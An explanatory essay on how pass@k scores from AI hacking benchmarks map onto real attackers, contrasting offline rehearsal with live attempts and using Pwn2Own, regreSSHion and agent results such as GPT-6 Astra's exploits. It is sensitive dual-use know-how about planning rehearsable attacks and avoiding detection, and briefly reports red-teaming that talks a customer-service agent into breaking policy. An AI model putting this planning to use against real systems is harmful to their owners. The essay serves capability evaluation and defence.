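# Offline and live-target retries in AI-assisted hacking: what repeated-attempt scores say about real attackers

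## What counts as an attempt, and how hacking tests score repeated ones

Researchers measure how well an AI model can hack by giving it a computer system to break into and a goal, such as reading a secret file. Many of these tests let the model try the same task several times and count the task as solved if any try works. Some real attackers can also keep trying until they succeed, while others get very few tries before the defender blocks them. Password guessing is the clearest example of this difference.

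Security researchers distinguish online from offline guessing. An online attacker submits guesses to the real login page, and the defender's server checks each one. An offline attacker has already stolen the server's password file, which on a well-run server contains only scrambled versions of the passwords, called hashes. The attacker can't practically turn a hash back into the password, but can scramble guesses the same way and check for a match on their own machines, where no server counts the failures.

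*Pushing on String* (Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot, 2016) estimates that an online attack can make at most about a million guesses per account (10^6), and a credible offline attack at least 100 trillion (10^14). The offline figure assumes an attacker who runs 1,000 graphics processors for four months against a million accounts, with each processor making a billion guesses per second. Those inputs give about 10^13 guesses per account, a tenth of the stated figure. But the paper offers only a coarse estimate, and a factor of ten makes little difference to a gap this wide.

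Login pages can allow far fewer than a million guesses. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards agency's rules for logging in to government services, cap consecutive failures at 100 for any one login method on an account. After that, the service must disable the method. Agencies may set lower limits. The cap balances the risk of a lucky guess against the nuisance of locking out real users. With 100 guesses, an attacker has about a one in 10,000 chance of hitting a six-digit code. The offline estimate is a trillion times this cap.

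A password that takes a billion guesses to find is therefore safe from guessing at the login page, but not once someone steals the password file. Making it ten times stronger changes neither outcome, which is why *Pushing on String* describes the range between the two estimates as a "don't care" region. The larger, offline estimate applies only if the attacker has the file. *An Administrator's Guide to Internet Password Research*, an earlier paper by the same three authors, found that offline attacks occur in much more limited circumstances than people generally believed, and in only a minority of the breaches reported around that time.

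### Attempts, offline copies and live targets

Attacks on software flaws divide in much the same way. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that someone could abuse, but it is "not yet an attack" (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026, *ExploitGym*). An exploit is code, or a sequence of actions, that uses the flaw to do something the system should not allow. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit is hard. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, meaning AI models that take actions with tools over many steps, on 100 tasks built from real vulnerabilities. The strongest agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6, triggered the flaw in 88 tasks but produced a working exploit in only 20.

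In that test the agent receives both the vulnerable program and the patched version, and can run, take apart and debug them. This gives it an offline copy, meaning the target's software on a machine that the attacker controls and can reset at will, and that nobody else watches. A separate "victim" service runs the vulnerable program and holds the freshly generated secret that the agent has to steal. The victim stands in for a live target, which is the real system that its owner is using and that the attacker cannot reset. It is more forgiving than a real target because the set-up includes no defender. In one successful run, the agent connected to the victim repeatedly to overcome the remaining randomness in the program's memory layout. On a live system, somebody could have noticed any of those connections.

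Test designers usually supply the offline copy too. *ReproBench* (2026) scores agents on building the vulnerable environment themselves, and notes that the other benchmarks start from a target someone has already built, packaged or set running. A real attacker has to obtain or build that copy first, just as the password thief has to steal the file.

In hacking tests, an attempt usually means one complete run of the agent from a fresh start, and I use the word that way here rather than for a single guess or connection. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026), which tested general-purpose coding agents on 104 web-application challenges, gives the clearest example of a fresh start. Before each run, the test software starts the target's container (a sealed-off software environment), plants a new random flag, and puts the agent in a random working directory. The flag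 is the secret string that proves a break-in, and changing it stops a model from scoring with one it has memorised. Each run also has a spending cap, set at $0.75 per challenge for the agents running GPT-5.

*EvoRiskBench* (2026), which tests AI agents for security risks rather than hacking skill, applies an even stricter rule. Its software destroys the container after every run, including failed ones, so that no files or session history carry over. Even then, the paper does not assume that simultaneous runs are independent if they share a host machine or call the same outside service. An attacker on a company's network gets no such reset, because the previous day's failed logins are still in the log.

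A single attempt can also include many failures. The agents in Wang and colleagues' test had two hours per task, could interact with the target over many rounds, and could ask a control server to reset it to a clean state. An agent might crash the target twenty times, reset it each time, succeed on the next try, and be scored as succeeding on its first attempt. *AIRTBench* (2025), a test of AI red teaming (attacking systems to find their weaknesses), gave most models ten passes at each of 70 challenges and also let the agent reset its environment when needed. A score for "one attempt" therefore may not mean one try at the target, and readers need to check what the agent could do within the run.

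### From single attempts to pass@k

The chance that a single attempt succeeds is called pass@1, and the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is pass@k. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 30%, the chance of at least one success is 51% in two attempts, 83.2% in five and 97.2% in ten. The formula describes one task at a time, and a test that averages over easy and hard tasks follows a different curve. It also assumes that p stays the same from one attempt to the next, which is largely true in a test that resets everything between runs. But the formula doesn't account for a failure that makes the next attempt harder or ends the attack.

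The score, pass@k, comes from research on writing computer programs, where failures of that kind hardly arise. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) tested software that translated plain-language descriptions of programs into code. The software succeeded 25.6% of the time using only its top-ranked translation, and 44.7% with a budget of 100 compilations to search through alternatives. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) adopted pass@k from that work to test an early code-writing model at OpenAI. The model solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. A wrong program wasted only a little computing time, and the researchers had tests to identify the right one.

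Nobody running such a test knows p, only that c of n recorded runs succeeded. Chen and colleagues gave the estimator that hacking tests have since inherited:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the share of possible selections of k runs that contain only failures.

In an invented example, an agent succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, so its pass@1 is 3/10, or 30%. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, and 21 of them contain only failures. The pass@5 estimate is therefore 1 − 21/252, or 91.7%.

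This is higher than the 83.2% that the first formula gives for a success rate of 30%. The estimator draws five different runs from the ten, so each failure drawn leaves fewer failures for the next draw. The first formula in effect puts each run back before drawing again, so it can count the same failure twice. The table compares the two methods for other results, and its last column gives the chance of each result for an agent whose true success rate is 30%.

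| Successes in 10 runs | pass@1 | pass@5 by the estimator | pass@5 by the first formula | Chance of this result if p is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50.0% | 41.0% | 12% |
| 2 | 20% | 77.8% | 67.2% | 23% |
| 3 | 30% | 91.7% | 83.2% | 27% |
| 4 | 40% | 97.6% | 92.2% | 20% |
| 5 | 50% | 99.6% | 96.9% | 10% |

An agent with a true rate of 30% has a true pass@5 of 83.2%. Chen and colleagues prove that the estimator averages exactly that figure over many repetitions of the ten-run test. The first formula averages about 76%. But the estimator's result can vary widely from one test to the next, and the same agent could easily score a pass@5 of 50% on one ten-run test and 97.6% on another. A pass@5 based on ten runs of a single task therefore has a wide margin of error.

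### One set of runs, two scores

The two kinds of score can differ widely in published hacking results. Wijayadi and colleagues gave their strongest agent three runs at each of 20 tasks and averaged over every possible selection of runs, which amounts to the same estimator. Its exploit rate was 11.7% for one attempt, 20.0% for two and 25.0% for three. These rates imply that the agent succeeded in 7 of its 60 runs, exploiting two tasks twice, three tasks once and no task in all three runs. It would be fair to report either that the agent can exploit a quarter of the tasks or that it fails in more than seven out of eight runs.

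Dhakal and colleagues count the challenges that an agent solves in at least one pass. Codex with GPT-5 solved 70 of the 104 challenges in each of its two passes, but not the same 70. It solved 81 at least once and only 59 both times. The authors also report this last figure, which they call "reliable". For some purposes, it is the most useful of these numbers.

OpenAI's September 2026 system card (safety report) for GPT-6 Astra gives both kinds of score for the security firm Irregular's test of long attack tasks. The model solved 9 of 10 challenges at least once, and its average success rate was 59%. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 6 of 10, and its average was 27%. A reader who saw only the "9 of 10" might mistake it for the odds that an attack succeeds.

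Researchers have also used the estimator for attacks where it is less clear that anyone could retry in private. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, applied it to attempts to talk an AI customer-service agent into breaking company rules, such as by cancelling a ticket that the airline does not let customers cancel. They ran each task four times. Against an airline agent built on GPT-4o, their method scored 70.0% at pass@1 (the ordinary attack success rate) and 79.2% at pass@2. In the test, the second conversation starts as though the first had never happened. A customer making a second attempt on a real airline would be using the live service, and the airline might have kept a record of the first attempt.

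A result from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) happens to match the invented example. AISI built a cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attack and defence. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of a whole company network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The estimator gives this result a pass@5 of 91.7%, as it would for any other task with the same count.

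An attacker who needs five attempts to write an exploit on their own machine uses computing time, and the target's owner never learns of the four that failed. When the task is taking over a company network, the attacker has to return after each failure to a network whose defenders may by then be looking for them. Whether 30% or 91.7% better describes an attacker may therefore depend on the stage of the attack.

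## Sorting an attack into steps that can be rehearsed and steps that cannot

Most break-ins mix work that the attacker can do in private with work that they can do only on the victim's systems. Suppose a criminal group wants the customer records of a company that uses a popular brand of VPN appliance, a box at the edge of the network that lets staff connect from home. The group has to:

- find a flaw in the appliance's software
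- write an exploit for it
- use the exploit on the company's own appliance
- find a working password inside the network
- log in to the customer database
- copy the records out

The group can buy the same appliance, search it for flaws and write the exploit on it, failing as often as it likes. It then uses the exploit on the company's live appliance, and every step after that also happens on a live system.

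The list should separate writing an exploit from using it, although hacking tests often score the two together. Practice can make the exploit more likely to work the first time it is used on the real target, but that use is still live, so even the best-prepared attack has at least one live step.

### Four questions to ask of each step

With the steps listed, ask of each one:

1. Can the attacker obtain the same software?
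2. Can they reproduce the version and settings that the target runs?
3. Can they tell, without touching the target, whether the step worked?
4. Does the result depend on secrets or randomness that exist only on the live machine?

An attacker without the target's software can't practise and has to make every attempt on the live target. If they have the software but the wrong version or settings, they can practise, but their copy may differ from the target in ways they don't know about.

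A verifier is a check that lets the attacker confirm a result on their own. For an exploit, it can be as simple as seeing whether the program on the attacker's own machine ran the attacker's command. Some steps have no verifier, such as writing an email meant to trick an accountant. A fraudster can draft a hundred versions, but only the accountant's reaction shows whether one works. The extra drafts help very little, because the fraudster can't tell which to send.

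Secrets and randomness limit what an attacker can rehearse, even on an otherwise perfect copy of the target. For example, practising on a copy of the victim's login page teaches the attacker nothing about the victim's password.

The table applies the questions to five common targets.

| Target | Same software? | Same version and settings? | Can the attacker check alone? | Live-only secrets or randomness? | Result |
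|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser | Yes, free to download | Usually close, if the victim keeps the defaults | Yes | Some: memory layout | Rehearsable |
| Network appliance | Usually, by buying one | Partly: the owner's settings may be unknown | Yes | Some: memory layout, passwords | Mostly rehearsable |
| Hosted web service | No, the provider keeps the code | No | Rarely | Yes: keys, other users' data | Live, apart from public components |
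| Company's internal network | Single products yes, the whole network no | Mostly not from outside | For single products only | Yes: accounts, passwords, monitoring | Live, with rehearsable parts |
| Login | Often, but it doesn't help | Often, but it doesn't help | Only with the stolen password file | Yes: the password | Live, unless the file has leaked |

These are typical answers, and anyone assessing a particular system should replace them with their own. Hosted services need the most care. An online bank or photo site runs on the provider's machines from code the provider doesn't release, but some of its components may be public. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, a suite of hacking challenges built from real systems, includes image libraries such as Pillow and ImageMagick, set up as a file-processing service would use them. If an attacker correctly guesses that a photo site uses one of these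 libraries, the single live step "break into the site" becomes two steps. The attacker can write a malicious image and test it against the library at home, and only the upload has to be done live.

An attacker can also open their own account on the service, practise on it, and check the result by looking at what happened to their own data. But this practice takes place on the provider's machines, where the provider may keep logs, so an assessor should count it as live.

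Whether a step can be rehearsed can change during an attack. An intruder may know almost nothing about a company's internal network from outside. Once inside, they may be able to copy a configuration file, an in-house program or the file of hashed passwords and study it offline. If they copy the hashed passwords, they can test guesses offline instead of on the live system. An assessor who sorts the steps only once, from the outside, will miss these changes.

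### A rehearsal by GPT-6 Astra

AI agents already rehearse on their own. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a challenge on a modern, fully updated phone, in which the agent had to tamper with a text message from an app that had permission to read messages but not to change or delete them. GPT-6 Astra reverse-engineered the relevant system software and found a flaw. It tested its exploit on app databases it owned, confirmed that it worked, and only then applied it to the target message.

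The challenge came from FrontierCyber, which gives the agent a goal but doesn't tell it how to reach it, so the agent itself chose to do a practice run. This was sensible because the agent could inspect its own databases to see whether the exploit had changed them. If those databases were on the same phone as the target message, as seems likely, the version and settings matched automatically. On somebody else's phone, security software might have noticed the practice run, so a careful attacker would buy the same model of phone and rehearse on that instead. Irregular describes a single case and doesn't say how often the agent rehearses, so the case shows only that the agent can rehearse.

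FrontierCyber comes closer to real conditions than most tests. Each challenge has three parts. The environment is the system under attack, such as a phone, router, database or hosted service. The objective is a fixed security outcome, such as reading a protected file, and a hidden flag proves that the agent reached it. The configuration sets the agent's starting access, tools, information and budget. Irregular builds the challenges from real software, often in its latest version, and does not plant vulnerabilities. Some challenges use an older version with a known flaw. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges.

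Irregular can also reset the systems so that every run starts from the same state. This makes the scores comparable, but it makes each target behave like an offline copy, even when the challenge represents a service that a real attacker could reach only live. Irregular lists detection pressure, where the agent must avoid triggering alarms or rate limits, as a possible future addition. For now, a solved challenge is better evidence that an agent can prepare an attack than that it can carry one out while a defender watches.

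### Why a confirmed exploit can fail on the real machine

The carry-over rate is the chance that an exploit confirmed on an offline copy works when first used on the live target. It can fall below 100% for several reasons.

The target may run a different version of the software from the one the attacker rehearsed on. Servers often announce their version to anyone who connects, but the announcement can mislead. In *Remote Unauthenticated Code Execution Vulnerability in OpenSSH Server (regreSSHion)* (2024), about a flaw in a program for logging in to servers remotely, the security company Qualys warns that the announcement may give only part of the version. Qualys also expected most suppliers to add the repair to older versions instead of moving their users to the new one, which means a repaired server could still look vulnerable from outside.

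Settings matter as much. According to Irregular, installing an app, enabling a service or changing one setting can create or remove a path for an attack. A real flaw can also be useless against a given target if the target never runs the faulty code or the attacker's input never reaches that code.

The live machine may have protections that the copy lacked. In one FrontierCyber challenge, GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in the part of a common browser that runs web pages' code, and wrote an exploit that took over the affected process. Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, which normally confines a compromised page. Irregular notes that a complete attack on an ordinary browser would need a second exploit to escape the sandbox. The first exploit alone therefore has a carry-over rate close to zero for an attacker who wants to control the victim's computer.

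However, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in tests led by human experts, the model built a full chain of exploits that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. This result measures something different from the previous one and is much closer to what an attacker needs. It also supports the browser's place in the table, since an attacker could do all of this work on their own machine.

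Finally, an exploit may depend on luck. Modern systems load programs at partly random memory addresses, so the attacker may have to guess the address an exploit needs. Other exploits work only if two events on the target happen at almost the same moment.

Version, settings and protections are questions of match, while memory layout and timing are largely questions of chance. A rough formula separates them:

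carry-over rate = m × r.

Here m is the chance that the target matches the copy in every way that matters to the exploit, and r is the chance that the exploit works on a matching machine. The formula assumes that the exploit always fails if the machines don't match. If m is 80% and r is 60%, the carry-over rate is 48%. The attacker can estimate r at home by running the exploit on a freshly restarted copy a hundred times and counting the successes, but usually has to guess m. Retrying on the live target helps only if the exploit failed by chance. If the target runs a repaired version, the same exploit will fail every time.

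### Pwn2Own: expert exploits on the organisers' machines

Few attackers publish their failure rates, but the Pwn2Own hacking contest comes close to measuring the carry-over rate for skilled people. It pays researchers to demonstrate exploits for previously unknown flaws in widely used products. Contestants prepare for as long as they like on their own machines, then run the exploit on a machine the organisers have set up.

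The Zero Day Initiative, the Trend Micro programme that runs the contest, allows each entry up to three attempts of ten minutes each, all within 30 minutes, not counting set-up. After a failure, contestants may use part of the remaining time to repair the exploit. In most categories, the targets run the latest, fully patched operating system with default settings, and the organisers tell contestants the exact versions and configurations when they register. The limits on attempts were the same in 2025, so the two years' Berlin events are easy to compare.

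The counts below come from daily reports by the organisation's Dustin Childs, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025) and *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026). An entry counts as successful if the exploit worked on stage, even if somebody had already reported the flaw, because a known flaw reduces the prize but does not affect whether the exploit carried over from rehearsal.

| Event | Entries tried | Worked | Failed | Success rate | Withdrawn |
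|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin 2025 | 30 | 26 | 4 | 87% | 0 |
| Berlin 2026 | 44 | 36 | 8 | 82% | 5 |
| Both | 74 | 62 | 12 | 84% | 5 |

About one exploit in six failed, even though experts had written the exploits and knew what they would face. In nine of the twelve failures, another team broke into the same product at the same event, so the problem was usually the particular exploit. Childs reports that on the second day of the 2026 event, a researcher from the security firm Rapid7 could not get an exploit for Microsoft SharePoint to work in time, and that another team succeeded the next day by chaining two flaws.

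Strong contestants failed too. Childs records that Sina Kheirkhah had two successful entries on the first day in 2025 and two failures on the second, and that STAR Labs won that year's contest despite a failure on the last day. The reports don't explain why individual exploits failed. Some may have been unreliable, and others may have used flaws that vendors fixed in the week between the close of registration and each event.

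Some of the withdrawn entries may also have been failures. In 2026, a contestant who withdrew after the start lost half the points the entry could have earned, so anyone with a working exploit had a reason to try it. Counting all five withdrawals as failures would lower the 2026 success rate from 82% to 73%.

The 84% is also a success rate within three tries, while the carry-over rate covers only the first. Childs gives each entry's outcome but not the number of tries it took. If every try had the same independent chance of success, 84% within three tries would mean about 45% on the first. The true first-try rate is probably higher, because some exploits would work every time and others never, but it can't be determined from these results.

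Real attackers may have a harder task than contestants because they may not know the target's version or settings, and its owner may be watching. In the formula, the contest sets m close to 100%, apart from late patches, and mostly measures r. Real attackers may also have an easier task, since they may have more than half an hour and many real machines lack the latest patches. The kind of product also matters. *Pwn2Own Ireland 2025* (Childs, 2025) reports no failures in 17 attempts on the first day, against targets that included a home printer.

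For a carefully prepared exploit against a known version with default settings, an 80% chance of success within three tries seems a reasonable starting estimate. The estimate should be lower for a single try or an unfamiliar configuration. These contests also don't show whether exploits written by AI agents carry over to live targets as well as those that experts bring to the contests.

### regreSSHion: a working exploit that needed thousands of tries

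The flaw that Qualys named regreSSHion shows that an attacker can have a confirmed exploit and still be far from using it successfully even once. The flaw affected OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to Linux servers remotely, and let an attacker take full control of a server without a password. OpenSSH is free to download, and the flaw was present in its default settings. An attacker could also see on a test machine whether the exploit had worked. The answers to three of the four questions therefore suggest that this step can be rehearsed.

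The last step cannot be rehearsed, because the exploit depended on timing and memory layout. Qualys' *regreSSHion* (2024) reports that getting the timing right took about 10,000 tries on average. On a then-current version, those tries took three to four hours. The researchers could guess the memory layout correctly only half the time, which raised the average to six to eight hours. The same 10,000 tries took one to two days on one older version and about a week on another, because those servers accepted fewer connections in a given time.

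These figures were measured under favourable conditions. Qualys attacked only virtual machines, over a mostly stable network link, and demonstrated the exploit on 32-bit systems. It had begun work on a 64-bit version, which it described as much harder. OpenSSH's release notes also give an average of six to eight hours under lab conditions, with the attacker making as many connections as the server would accept.

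Doubling the 10,000 tries to allow for the memory layout gives about 20,000, or roughly a 0.005% chance of success per try. An attacker whom nobody stops would still get in eventually, and would have about a 63% chance of doing so within the first 20,000 tries. If the server's owner blocked the attacker after 100 tries, the same exploit would have about a 0.5% chance of succeeding.

The attack's attempts are also easy to see in the server's logs, where Qualys told administrators to look for many lines recording a timeout before authentication. The OpenSSH release that fixed the flaw also made retries harder in general. OpenSSH's *Call for testing* explains that the server can now penalise an address that repeatedly fails to log in or appears to have crashed the server.

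Rehearsal helps here because the attacker can develop the exploit and learn roughly how many tries it will take. But the attacker still has to get lucky on each live server, however many times the exploit has worked offline. A test score can hide this because a single scored attempt may include thousands of connections.

### Two ways to sort a step wrongly

Attackers can't download an online bank's code, so their first pass would take place on the live site, and the bank might react before the second. In Dhakal and colleagues' web-application test, the agent solved 70 of 104 challenges in a single pass and 81 at least once over repeated passes. The 70 is the better starting point for assessing the bank. Using the 81 on the grounds that attackers can always try again would wrongly treat a hosted service as something they can copy. Even using the 70 means assuming that the bank's site resembles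 the challenges and that nobody interferes during the first pass.

The opposite error is to treat an obtainable product as live-only. If an attacker can buy the same firewall a company uses, they can make three attempts at home and contact the company only if one succeeds. The 25.0% score for three attempts in Wijayadi and colleagues' test is then a better guide than the 11.7% for one. A network manager who used the single-attempt score, assuming the attacker gets only one attempt at the company's firewall, would underestimate by more than half the chance that the attacker arrives with a working exploit. The carry-over rate would reduce either figure.

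For some products, the assessor has to find out who runs the software before deciding whether an attacker can rehearse the step. A company can run SharePoint on its own servers, using software that an attacker can also install, or rent it from Microsoft as an online service. Pwn2Own contestants attack the installed version, so their success is much weaker evidence of an attacker's chances against the online service.

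## Scoring the rehearsed steps with retries allowed

An attacker can make fifty attempts at an exploit in private, but then has to choose one to use on the live target. If they can't tell which of the fifty works, making so many has gained them nothing. A pass@k score doesn't measure the ability to choose correctly, because the test's grader identifies the successful attempt.

### Choosing the attempt that worked

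Scores on SRE-Bench show how much can depend on whether retries are allowed. The benchmark tests reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled form, without the source code. Attackers often have to do this before they can look for flaws in a commercial product. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi et al., 2026) describes 19 programs that experts wrote from scratch, so that no model could have seen them in training. The researchers built 262 versions with different settings and protections, and set six tasks on each. With its safeguards off and no spending cap, GPT-6 Astra completed all six tasks in 88.0% of single attempts, and at least once in four attempts for 99.2% of the versions.

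Astra failed 126 of its 1,048 attempts. It had both successes and failures on 69 versions, which implies that it succeeded all four times on 191 versions and never on two. Someone who made four attempts at each version and picked one at random would be right only 88.0% of the time, and only 57% of the time on the 69 mixed versions. Reaching 99.2% requires recognising a correct answer, and Spence and colleagues did not test any way of doing that.

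Another AI model might be able to choose among the attempts. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let models submit many answers in a run and usually counted the run as a success if any answer was right. Scores on most of their benchmarks fell when only the first or last answer counted. In a small pilot, a language model that picked among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks. But those benchmarks covered subjects such as medicine and mathematics, so the pilot is weak evidence about hacking.

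Exploit developers mostly avoid the problem because they can see whether an exploit worked. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) checked database attacks in *AGENTCYBERRANGE* by planting a random string in the database and testing whether the agent's attack could read it. An attacker with an offline copy of the target can do the same.

Bug reports are harder to check, because when a model reads a program's code and reports a flaw, somebody has to find out whether the flaw is real and whether an attacker could use it. Even in FrontierCyber, where a hidden flag proves a complete attack, Irregular uses expert reviewers to interpret partial findings.

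Even a reproducible crash may not show which flaw an agent found. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this problem in SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether agents can find known flaws in the part of a browser that runs web pages' code. The public grader runs the agent's input on the vulnerable version, a patched version and the latest version. OpenAI found that this did not reliably trace the flaw to the right source files, so it added a second AI agent to audit the first one's work.

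Attackers don't need to know which flaw they have found, as long as the exploit works. Some test verifiers are therefore stricter than an attacker's would be. On ExploitGym, for example, OpenAI gave no credit for an exploit that captured the flag through a flaw other than the intended one.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

Verified best-of-k means making k attempts offline and keeping one that the verifier confirms. If the verifier is always right, the chance of getting a working exploit equals pass@k. If it misses some real successes, the attacker only needs more attempts. False positives, where it confirms a failed attempt, do more harm to the attacker, who stops searching and keeps an exploit that doesn't work.

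Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. The verifier confirms every real success, but also a fraction f of the failures, and the attacker keeps the first attempt it confirms. The chance that it confirms any one attempt is

c = p + (1 − p)f.

A share p/c of the confirmed attempts really work, so

chance of a working exploit within k attempts = (p/c) × [1 − (1 − c)^k].

As the number of attempts grows, the part in square brackets approaches 1 and the whole expression approaches p/c, which it cannot exceed. The table shows the result when p is 5%.

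| Failures wrongly confirmed | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | 100% |
| 1% | 5% | 38.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 5% | 32.9% | 51.0% | 51.3% |
| 10% | 5% | 27.3% | 34.5% | 34.5% |

A 5% error rate matters so much because there are 19 failures for every success, and the verifier can wrongly confirm any of them. Harder tasks need a better verifier. If only 1% of attempts succeed and the verifier wrongly confirms 1% of failures, about half of the attempts it confirms are real successes.

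The attacker can also check a confirmed exploit again on a freshly restarted copy. If the verifier's mistakes are random, a second check cuts a 5% error rate to 0.25% and raises the ceiling from 51.3% to 95.5%. It doesn't help if the mistake is built into the method, because a verifier that treats any crash as proof of control will accept the same useless crash every time.

For most exploits, false positives should be rare, because the attacker can see whether a harmless command ran. Pass@k is then a reasonable score for the rehearsal, to be multiplied by the carry-over rate for the first live use. For bug reports or reverse engineering, pass@k is an upper bound on the attacker's success, and pass@1 is a better estimate unless there is evidence that the attacker can pick out the right answer.

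### What a success costs

Offline attempts don't alert the target, but they still cost money. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. If an average run costs C and succeeds with probability p, this is C/p. Irregular gives two examples from its own challenges, both for a model that was among the best at the time.

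| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost of a run | Average cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting the incorrect use of a cryptographic scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving between machines and exploiting a publicly known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

At a success rate of only 1.7%, an attacker who can keep trying needs about 59 runs on average to succeed. Those runs cost $224, which many criminals could afford. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved when a success is this affordable.

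The $224 is an average, so some attackers will need to spend more. With a budget of $224, an attacker has about a 63% chance of at least one success. For a 90% chance, they need 135 runs, which cost about $514.

Successful runs cost less than average because the agent stops when it reaches the goal, while a failing agent may continue until it hits the limit. The gap is large in the second example, where Irregular allowed each run up to 1,000 steps. If every success had cost exactly $7.15, an attacker who stopped each run at that amount would have paid about $172 per success instead of $965. In practice, some successes probably cost more, and the attacker would have missed those.

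When successes are rare, the cost estimate can also be far off. Irregular doesn't say how many runs it made, but one success in 24 would give a rate of about 4.16%. That result would be compatible with true success rates from about 0.1% to 21%, and so with costs from about $38,000 down to $190 per success.

If the model never succeeds, Irregular recommends reporting how much the evaluators spent before stopping. As a rule of thumb, if n runs produce no successes, the true success rate is probably below 3/n (95% confidence). The expected cost per success is then probably more than a third of the money spent. For example, spending $10,000 without a success suggests a cost per success above about $3,300, while stopping after $2 suggests only that it is above about $0.67.

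Human checking can cost more than running the model. Suppose each run in the first example produced a bug report that took $15 of an expert's time to check. The cost per success would rise from $224 to ($3.81 + $15)/0.017, or about $1,106. An attacker may also have to buy a phone or appliance to practise on, though that cost doesn't grow with the number of attempts.

Irregular acknowledges several limits to its measure:

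- Skilled attackers with their own tools may pay less than the evaluators did, while unskilled ones may be unable to reproduce the test set-up.
- Prices change. A success that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year, so Irregular suggests reporting the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as well as dollars.
- Tests often leave out the defences and monitoring of a live system, which can change the cost as well as the success rate.
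- If a failed attempt could expose the attacker or close off the attack, the chance of success matters more than the cost.

The last two limits matter much less for work on an offline copy.

### Why retries gain less than the formula predicts

The pass@k formula describes a single task, and it gives too high a figure when applied to the average success rate across easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds 10% of the time on half the tasks in a test and never on the others. Its average success rate is 5%, and applying the formula to that average gives 92.3% of tasks solved within 50 attempts each. The real figure is 49.7%, because the agent solves nearly all of the first half and none of the second.

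The same thing happens in real tests. The table compares published results with what the formula predicts from the average success rate.

| Test and agent | Attempts | Average for one attempt | Solved at least once | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PenForge, web applications | 5 | 20.5% | 30.0% | 68.2% |
| AgentCyberRange, company networks, GPT-5.5 | 3 | 31.7% | 43.9% | 68.1% |
| AgentCyberRange, web applications, GPT-5.5 | 3 | 16.1% | 28.2% | 40.9% |
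| SRE-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 | 55.9% | 68.7% | 96.2% |

The first row comes from *PenForge* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that studies a web application and then creates specialised agents to attack it. The researchers ran it five times on each of 40 applications with known critical flaws, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. They gave the system the application's address and eight possible types of attack, but not the specific flaw. Its success rates imply 41 successes in 200 attempts, all on the same 12 applications, where it succeeded in about 3.4 of every five attempts. Another five attempts on each of the other 28 would probably add few successes.

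Liu and colleagues tested attacks on web applications and, separately, on eight simulated company networks. In their tables, the column "Pass@3 (Avg.)" gives the average success rate over three runs, which estimates pass@1. The usual pass@3 is in the column "Pass@3 (Max)". This section uses the network results only to show how much retries add, since a real attacker would be retrying on a live network.

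In the web test, GPT-5.5 found 31 of the 110 vulnerabilities in at least one of its three runs. The published counts imply that it found five in every run, 12 in two runs and 14 in only one. On average, each run found nearly five vulnerabilities that the other two missed, so further runs would probably have kept finding new ones, unlike in the PenForge test. The formula overestimates both results, but the pattern of successes across runs shows where more attempts are likely to help.

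When tasks differ this much, each failure is also evidence that the agent can't solve the task. In the invented example, an attacker who picks a task at random has a 50% chance of picking one that the agent can solve. After ten failures, the chance that the task is solvable has fallen to 26%, and the chance that the next attempt succeeds has fallen from 5% to 2.6%, whereas the formula would still give 5%.

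Averaging across tasks can also distort the expected cost per success. In the same example, the agent needs 20 runs per success across the whole test. An attacker who cares about only one task would need ten runs on average if the agent can solve it, and would never succeed if it can't. This figure is therefore most useful when evaluators calculate it separately for each task, as Irregular did.

Repeated attempts at a task can also all fail because the agent keeps making the same mistake. On three of the benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues used, none of which tested hacking, at least 92% of the unsuccessful runs ended because the model had begun to repeat essentially the same answer. Starting afresh sometimes helps. In one of Liu and colleagues' runs, GPT-5.5 attacked a vulnerable service with a ready-made tool and failed, but in another it wrote its own exploit and took over the machine.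 Tests that repeat the same set-up may therefore underestimate how much retries help an attacker who changes the model, tools or instructions between attempts.

The safest approach is to use the measured pass@k and not extrapolate it beyond the number of attempts the evaluators made. If an assessor has only an average success rate, the formula gives an upper limit on pass@k for attempts with the same set-up.

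### Current scores and the budgets behind them

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored well above its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol on several tests of work that attackers can largely rehearse. But the headline scores don't all count attempts the same way.

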